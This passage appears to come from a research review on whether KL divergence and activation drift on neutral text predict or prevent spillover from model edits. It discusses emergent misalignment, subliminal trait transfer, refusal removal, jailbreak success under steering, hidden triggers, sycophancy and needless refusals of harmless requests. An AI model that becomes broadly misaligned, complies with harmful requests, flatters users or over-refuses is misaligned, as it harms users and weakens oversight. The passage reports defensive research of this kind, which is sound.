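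Divergence on factual sentences is a poor guide to divergence on psychological ones. In Llama, the depressed version moved more than twice as far as the paranoid version on factual sentences, but the two moved about equally far on psychological ones. The ratio between the two divergences ranges from 1.8 to 4.0, but it would need to be roughly constant to calibrate a footprint. With ten prompts, the intervals are wide (0.25 to 0.75 for Llama's 0.50), so some of this variation is noise.

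For Qwen, Milano and Marocco also trained two controls, one that picked reactions at random and one that picked negative reactions unconnected to any disorder. They gave every version standard questionnaires for depression and paranoia, and recorded how much probability it put on the unhealthy answers:

| Qwen trained to pick | Depression | Paranoia | JSD, psychological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy reactions | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
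| Depressed reactions | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Paranoid reactions | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Random reactions | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Negative reactions | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

Every version that scores higher than the healthy one also has a higher divergence, as supporters of footprints hope. Within that group, higher scores don't always come with higher divergence. The negative version has the highest combined score on the two questionnaires, but a lower divergence than the depressed or paranoid versions. Nobody trained the random version toward either disorder, yet its scores rose by about 0.2 on both questionnaires. Training toward depression raised paranoia by only 0.11, and training toward paranoia raised depression by 0.10. The random version therefore had more unintended change than the depressed and paranoid versions, but less divergence.

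Five versions of one model are limited evidence, and the whole study covers only two model families. It is also limited as evidence about an edit's footprint, because the first table gives divergences from a healthy fine-tuned version, whereas someone checking an edit would compare the model with the original. That comparison would include the effect of training a chatbot to answer with a single digit, which cancels out when both versions had such training. Milano and Marocco also scored the questionnaires using single-token probabilities, so their measure of behaviour is similar to their measure of divergence.

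Single-token scores can miss differences that appear in longer answers. In the experiment on ten edited facts, Pope and colleagues found that scores on 135 personality categories moved by only 0.015 on average. How far a category's score moved had almost no correlation (below 0.08) with how easily a judge could tell the two models' longer answers apart.

There is some reason to expect a shift in activations to carry over from one kind of text to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. But both sets of prompts were connected with the behaviour. For divergence on neutral inputs to rise with unwanted behaviour, the overlap would also have to extend to unrelated text, such as text about museums.

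### Refusals that weaken under benign steering

Changed values can also show up clearly in KL, if it is measured on the right requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chatbots for ordinary product reasons. One vector was meant to stop them refusing harmless requests, and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors were built from harmless instructions, and both worked. For example, Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON from Llama 2 7B rose from 61% to 74%.

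They then gave the models 400 harmful requests, as written. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 2% of them without a vector and to 38.5% with the vector against needless refusals. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because that vector has nothing to do with refusing.

Xiong and colleagues computed KL at each token of the reply, on ordinary and harmful requests, to see where the predictions had changed. KL was highest at the first few tokens for both kinds of request, then fell quickly to a stable level. The peak was especially high on harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing chatbots with their base models.

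KL therefore showed where the change in values appeared, both by kind of request and by position in the reply. But ordinary requests are still not a good substitute for harmful ones. Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests could only fall from 2% to 0%, while its harmful answers rose by 36.5 percentage points. Someone who tested only ordinary requests would have seen the model become slightly more helpful. The study also doesn't compare peak KL with the amount of harm across many vectors, as the ideal test requires.

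Sadeghi and Becker give a reason why one edit can have such different effects. Their vector toward admitting ignorance raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 points on questions the models got wrong with confidence, far less than on questions they got wrong inconsistently. The KL on neutral text was identical because the edit was the same. How far an edit moves behaviour depends on how closely matched the alternatives were beforehand, and neutral text doesn't reveal this for refusals.

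### Compressed models that add steps to a procedure

Footprints have a better record of tracking ability. Perplexity identifies badly damaged models, and Nguyen and colleagues' weighted distance for steering closely followed benchmark accuracy. But most of these tests ask for short answers, and *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) reports a failure that appears when a model has to follow instructions as an agent.

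Compressed models were given a written procedure of ten ordered steps plus a conditional one, with a second procedure as a distraction, and were asked for the exact steps of the first. The measure was the number of steps in the answer that didn't belong to that procedure. Some of these may have come from the second procedure, so "invented" steps can include copied steps as well as made-up ones.

They compressed the models in two ways. Low-rank truncation breaks each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest ones. Pruning sets the smallest individual weights to zero. A practitioner would normally accept a compressed model if its perplexity rose by no more than 15%, its score on a general knowledge test held up and its layers responded to random inputs much as the original's did. These are the increases in invented steps per request over the uncompressed model:

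| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mild truncation | 1.07 | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral 7B | Stronger truncation | 1.20 | 2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral 7B | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mild truncation | 1.09 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger truncation | 1.29 | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
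| Llama 3.1 8B | Pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Qwen3-8B | Truncation | 1.17 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 |

On Mistral, the mildly truncated copy had the smallest rise in perplexity of the three but added nearly two steps to every procedure, while the pruned copy had a larger rise and added none. On Llama, checking perplexity would have caught the problem, because it was up 29% by the time the model was inventing steps. Kennedy and Kennedy also count the Qwen copy as having passed, but its perplexity ratio of 1.17 is over their limit of 1.15, so only Mistral clearly passed the check while inventing steps.

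Their explanation is that what matters is how coherent the error is, in combination with its size. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the original and compressed weights $W$. They compute

$$\text{coherent fraction} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i^2(\Delta W)}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

with the sums taken over all the weight matrices. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$, which give the size of the error along each of its main directions, largest first. To see why this might matter, take an error with a total squared size of 16. If all of it lies along one direction, it displaces an input of length one in that direction by 4. If it is spread evenly over 16 directions, it displaces any such input by only 1. A coherent error leaves most inputs alone and hits a few hard, and an average over ordinary text mostly sees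 the inputs it leaves alone.

In these data, every copy that invented steps had a coherent fraction above 0.007 and an error rate above 1%, and no other copy exceeded both cutoffs. The pruned Mistral copy had twice the error rate of the mildly truncated one (3.2% against 1.6%), so ranking the two by error rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

There is little evidence for this account. Kennedy and Kennedy fitted the cutoffs to the same six copies of Mistral and Llama that they classify, and the coherent fractions hardly differ, at 0.8% to 0.9% for truncation and 0.5% to 0.6% for pruning. They treat rounding weights as an incoherent kind of error, but a model with rounded weights also invented steps once they rounded coarsely enough. They also didn't measure next-token KL, which might have detected what perplexity missed.

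If coherence matters, edits should worry people more than compression. A ROME edit adds a rank-1 matrix, so its coherent fraction is 1, the highest possible. Milano and Marocco trained their models with add-on matrices of rank 16, so the top eight directions hold at least half of the change in each matrix. Such edits could have error rates far below 1%, and nobody seems to have tested whether the account carries over to them.

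### What the largest divergences turn out to be

The average KL on a set of texts hides which tokens contributed to it, so one could go straight to the tokens with the highest values and see what changed there. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried this. One model answered real user requests, and both models then scored every token of the answers. Each position got the score

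$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' distributions, estimated like the KL from the 20 most likely tokens. At the positions with the highest scores, each model wrote 20 short continuations, and an AI judge described how the two sets differed. The differences were mostly formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around an equation, or the style of a heading. Others were small changes of wording.

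The score is part of the reason. Suppose one model writes double dollar signs 99.9% of the time at some position and the other writes a single dollar sign 99.9% of the time. The KL is 6.9 nats, and because both entropies are tiny, the score is about 436. The edit from the previous section that cuts refusals of a harmful request from 99% to 5% has a KL of 2.9 nats and a score of about 11, so it would rank well below the punctuation change.

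The example answers come from two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that differed in formatting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Two methods that compared whole answers also found mostly differences in formatting and tone. The examples therefore don't show that KL missed a deeper difference, since there may not have been one.

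Elsewhere in the same study there was. Kempf and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-7B that other training had made broadly misaligned, through risky financial advice, and compared its answers to ordinary requests with the original's. An AI judge then checked three of the resulting descriptions on 500 new requests:

| How the fine-tuned model differed | Share of requests where the judge saw a difference | Share of those where it was in the expected direction |
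|---|---|---|
| Much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| More invented or false information | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |

These rows roughly separate style, ability and values, and they suggest that divergence on ordinary requests would mostly reflect shorter answers. The average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68, which under teacher forcing appears as a higher probability of stopping at the end of many sentences. The harmful advice, which is the reason to worry about this model, affected about one request in thirty.

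Another model, a Gemma 2 9B, had learned in fine-tuning to assume that the user is a woman. It clearly made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of 1,000 ordinary requests gave the assumption much chance to appear, and on those the fine-tuned model made it no more often than the original did. The two models still differed in many ways, because the fine-tuned model's answers had become shorter, more repetitive and less accurate. Divergence measured on those requests would probably have been large, and almost none of it would have come from the trait the model learned in training.

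## Whether limiting divergence prevents unwanted behaviour

If a small divergence on neutral text meant little spillover, forcing the divergence down during an edit should prevent spillover. This is a harder test than checking for a correlation across finished edits, where divergence and spillover can rise together just because some edits are stronger than others. Training with a penalty on divergence favours any change that achieves the intended edit while keeping divergence small, including a change whose harm the divergence doesn't measure.

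A measure can also pass this test because the penalty is heavy enough to stop the model from changing at all, which rules out spillover. The test therefore also has to include a check that the model learned what the edit was meant to teach. Fact editors such as MEND and KLOD already train with KL penalties, but they were tested on facts. Most of the evidence about dispositions comes from attempts to prevent emergent misalignment.

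### A narrow harmful task with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. This setting is good for testing whether limiting divergence prevents unwanted behaviour because the intended change is narrow, the spillover is broad, and researchers can score both.

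Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used it to compare ways of preventing the spillover. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of 5,400 training examples each, one of insecure code and the others of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. To measure spillover, they asked the models 24 open-ended general questions, and an AI judge rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

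They also asked the model held-out questions from the training domain and counted harmful answers as successes. This measures whether the model learned its training data, which matters to a company that sells fine-tuning.

Two of their methods penalise distance from the original model. The KL penalty adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

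Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is low when the model predicts the training answers well, $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the original (which they presume to be safe), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The activation penalty, called LDIFS, has the same form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\|_2^2$$

The vector $x_\theta$ concatenates the model's activations at every token and every fifth layer, so this is close to a penalty on representation drift.

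Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL on the fine-tuning examples themselves, harmful advice included. The penalty therefore limits how far the model's predictions move on the text it is learning from, and nobody measured what happened on neutral text. These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over the four datasets, in percent:

| Safeguard during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
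|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| 5% ordinary data mixed in | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% selected data mixed in | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 90% to 92% on each dataset, and by 86% to 100% in the larger model. It also nearly halved what the model learned, so part of the benefit may come from a weaker edit. Their results at other strengths help to separate the two effects:

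| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

At 0.03, broad misalignment fell by 43% while harmful answers in the trained domain fell by only 4%. This is the best evidence that limiting divergence prevents spillover rather than just weakening the edit. From 0.3 upwards, the model learned little of the harmful behaviour in its training data, so there was little that could spill over. Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting once, and two runs on legal advice at 0.1 gave 2.2% and 3.0%, so small differences mean little.

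The activation penalty had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested. It also left the harmful answers in the trained domain unchanged, so it may have been too weak to limit how far the activations moved. Unless someone also measures that movement, the result provides little evidence about drift as a measure.

### What the KL penalty costs

To see whether the KL penalty blocks harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented a task in which arithmetic symbols change their meaning. If plus and times swap, for example, 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to between 30% and 38% on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, where it had started. The model trained with the penalty still did well on a version that kept the usual meanings.

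The penalty didn't reduce the model's gains on Faroese reading comprehension. Its score rose from 0% to 41.6% without the penalty and to 44.6% with it. The Faroese and arithmetic tasks both started near zero, so a low starting score doesn't predict which tasks the penalty will block. Perhaps the penalty blocked the arithmetic task because that task, unlike the Faroese one, contradicts something the model already predicts with confidence.

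They also trained a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 1.0, it fell to 61%.

The protection may not last either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a little further training without the KL penalty lets the misalignment spread.

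### Methods that don't limit divergence

The persona-vector method adds a direction for "evil" to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction. It cut broad misalignment by 96.6% on average, the largest reduction of any method, but it also reduced learning in the trained domain. It failed badly in the reinforcement learning experiment, where the model scored 66% with a weak vector, no better than without training, and 38% with a strong one.

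Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a training prompt that describes the model as an evil assistant. It helped much more in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer to mix a few harmless conversations into the training data. Randomly chosen ones worked fairly well but left many incoherent answers. To choose better, they scored each candidate conversation $d$ by how much worse a misaligned model predicts it than the original does:

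$$s_d = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orig}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orig}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss per token of the answer, or log perplexity. The misaligned loss is averaged over several deliberately misaligned models, none of them trained on the dataset under test. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the original's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. Refusals were then dropped because too many of them made the model incoherent.

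This selected data cut broad misalignment by 94.3% on average without hurting performance on the harmless tasks. In the larger model, though, adding 5% extra data still left up to 7.9% of answers misaligned, and only 50% extra data brought all four datasets below 1%. The method uses perplexity to find the texts on which a safe model and an unsafe one differ most, which is a better use of perplexity than averaging it over encyclopedia sentences.

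Stopping training sooner may also work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned the task. Results in this setting are also somewhat fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the data. When the lengths were evened out, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. A result from four datasets and one family of models could easily depend on a similar detail.

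### Traits hidden in harmless data

KL penalties have also worked where the training data look harmless. The cat-loving model that Minder and colleagues studied was trained only on number lists from a copy of itself that liked cats. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a KL penalty against such transfers in five open models, each trained on number sequences or worked mathematics problems written by a copy with a favourite animal. The penalty, which kept the model close to the original, was at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then faded to zero.

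After training on numbers, the probability that a model named the copy's favourite animal rose by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and by 0.2 with it. After training on mathematics, it rose by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.85 with it. The models still learned mathematics with the penalty, improving their accuracy by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without it. These averages combine different results across models. Most of the transfer through mathematics came from Gemma 3 4B, and the penalty reduced Llama 3 8B's improvement in accuracy by about seven points.

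A penalty applied only near the end of training worked worse than one applied at the start. Once the model has picked up the trait, penalizing divergence from the original seems mostly to hinder useful learning.

A narrower constraint may have even fewer side effects. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares a KL penalty with one that limits movement only along the direction of the unwanted trait. The narrower penalty reduced a model's score for malicious responses to 6.5 with no measurable side effects. The KL penalty reached 3.6 at its strongest and 26.3 at its weakest, and its side effects grew with every increase in strength. The margins on the low scores are about five points, so the two methods protect about equally well at their best. The narrower penalty requires knowing the trait in advance. So does the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization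 with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, which removes directions for unwanted concepts during training.

### Training a model to ignore its steering

The same idea appeared earlier for steering. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, wanted to steer a chatbot away from harmful requests without making it worse at everything else. Their method, KL-then-steer, first trains the model so that its steered predictions on ordinary requests match the original's unsteered ones. It minimises

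$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_v$ comes from the model in training with steering vector $v$ added, $p_0$ comes from the original model, and $x$ is an ordinary request. The vectors $V$ stand for unpleasant concepts such as crime and anger, added at random strengths. After this training, one steers the model as usual.

They tested Llama 2 7B with a vector meant to increase refusals of harmful requests. They measured how often two kinds of attack got harmful answers, and used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, to measure general helpfulness:

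| Model | Steering strength | Success of ordinary jailbreaks | Success of a stronger attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL training | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At the middle strength, KL training recovered about four fifths of the helpfulness lost to steering. At the highest strength it recovered only about a quarter, with no loss of safety. The paper's headline claim that the method prevents 44% of jailbreaks is based on KL training combined with separate safety training. In the paper's main table, that combination reduces jailbreak success by only a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%.

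The KL training also helped with a vector for reducing sycophancy. Steering the same model with this vector made it pick the user's suggested answer 45% less often. At a given steering strength, it picked that answer less often than the original model did and was more accurate.

No later study seems to have retested KL-then-steer. More recently, Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat plain prompting on the trade-off between intended effect and side effects in either model they tested. Stickland and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for prompts that urge caution, which lowered MT-Bench scores to 3.54 and 4.44 because the model began refusing harmless requests. The two studies used different models and tried to change different things.

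KL-then-steer trains a model so that steering barely changes its predictions on benign text, yet steering still has its intended effect on jailbreak prompts. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to how different jailbreak prompts are from the ordinary requests used in training. The remaining effect was intended here, but divergence on ordinary requests would be just as low if that effect were harmful. Xiong and colleagues came close to that case by accident, when a vector meant to reduce needless refusals also weakened necessary ones.

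### Harm without extra drift

The clearest evidence against relying on the size of a change comes from Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*. They studied fine-tuning that removes a chatbot's refusals. Their harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 unseen malicious requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by a separate moderation model.

In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while the average distance between the model's activations and the original's stayed at about 35. Training on a harmless task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, moved the activations further, so ranking the models by this distance would have flagged the harmless one. Distance between the weights did not track the harmful score either. It fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while the score rose from 8 to 73.

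Lu and colleagues don't specify the text on which they measured drift, so this isn't strictly a test on neutral inputs. They also set out to find whether harmful behaviour could return under a constraint on drift, and found that it could. A customer with ordinary data has no reason to end up with such a model. But a safety measure should hold up against deliberate attempts to defeat it, and the constraint didn't.

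Their alternative is to hold the model still on a handful of high-risk requests, which they call anchors. Let $x'_1,\dots,x'_K$ be the anchors and $h_\theta(x')$ the last-layer activation at the final token of a request. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x'_k)\big\|_2^2$$

They compared it with published defences on four tasks, using training data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. These are the averages:

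| Defence | What it restrains | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Drift in activations | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Lisa | Distance between weights | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | Predictions for the first few tokens of a reply | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Eight anchors | Last-layer activations on high-risk requests | 5.7 | 78.2 |

The anchors did not reduce task performance. A single anchor worked nearly as well, cutting the harmful score on one task from 67.8 to about 6. The anchors also cut the harmful score from 65.7 to 4.7 against a hidden trigger.

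Anchoring one request can protect against so many others because the original model represents malicious requests similarly. Their average squared distance from one anchor was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. The choice of layer also matters, because later layers could undo the protection. Anchoring any of the earlier layers tested left the harmful score above 50.

The last-layer activation at the end of a request determines the probabilities of the reply's first token. An anchor therefore acts as a divergence penalty at the point where, according to Qi and colleagues, most of a chatbot's safety training is concentrated. Their method, DeepAlign, also works there, but on the replies in the customer's training data, and it lowered performance on tasks with one-word answers. Lu and colleagues' results thus suggest that it matters where divergence is measured.

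### Where the penalty applies and how strong it is

The same pattern appears in work on sycophancy. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, on data in which every answer a user proposed was correct. The model improved at mathematics but also became more willing to confirm users' wrong answers, including about capital cities and medicine.

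They tried to prevent this with a KL penalty on examples of an assistant correcting users who had named the wrong capital. The penalty looked promising overall, though the results varied widely over six runs. But on questions about greatest common divisors, it gave protection only when the examples were also about greatest common divisors.

The choice of text also mattered when they repeated the emergent misalignment experiment with harmful medical advice. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly lowered the model's general alignment, while a KL penalty on the same examples raised it and reduced task performance less. Kaczér and colleagues had good results from mixing in about 270 randomly chosen conversations. The models and scoring differ, but the number of examples is almost the same, so the content of the examples probably explains much of the difference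 in results. Azarbal and colleagues also did better with a larger and more varied safety dataset.

The strongest objection to the view that the choice of text matters most is that Kaczér and colleagues computed their KL penalty on advice about law or medicine, and it still prevented misaligned answers to general questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in overlapping directions on training and evaluation prompts, which may explain this result. But the penalised text was the harmful advice itself, which introduces the unwanted change and is far from neutral.

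The penalty's strength still matters when it is applied to the right prompts. Broad misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' tests fell from 10.7% to almost nothing as the strength, λ, rose from 0.03 to 0.3, and Lu and colleagues' anchors gave too little protection at strengths of 5 or below. If the penalty is applied to a set without risky prompts, no strength is guaranteed to be enough, because even zero divergence on that set doesn't limit how much the replies to risky prompts change.

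Nobody seems to have properly compared the effects of limiting KL divergence on different kinds of input. The experiment would repeat one edit, holding the KL to the same value on neutral text, on the training data or on high-risk prompts, and score a long list of dispositions each time. Lu and colleagues scored only harmful compliance, on requests much like their anchors.

Choosing where to limit divergence requires the list of traits that measuring a footprint was supposed to make unnecessary. For refusals, the list can be very short, because the model represents most malicious requests similarly. Sycophancy seems to vary more across topics. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, a model that still corrected people about capital cities could agree with their mistakes in arithmetic.
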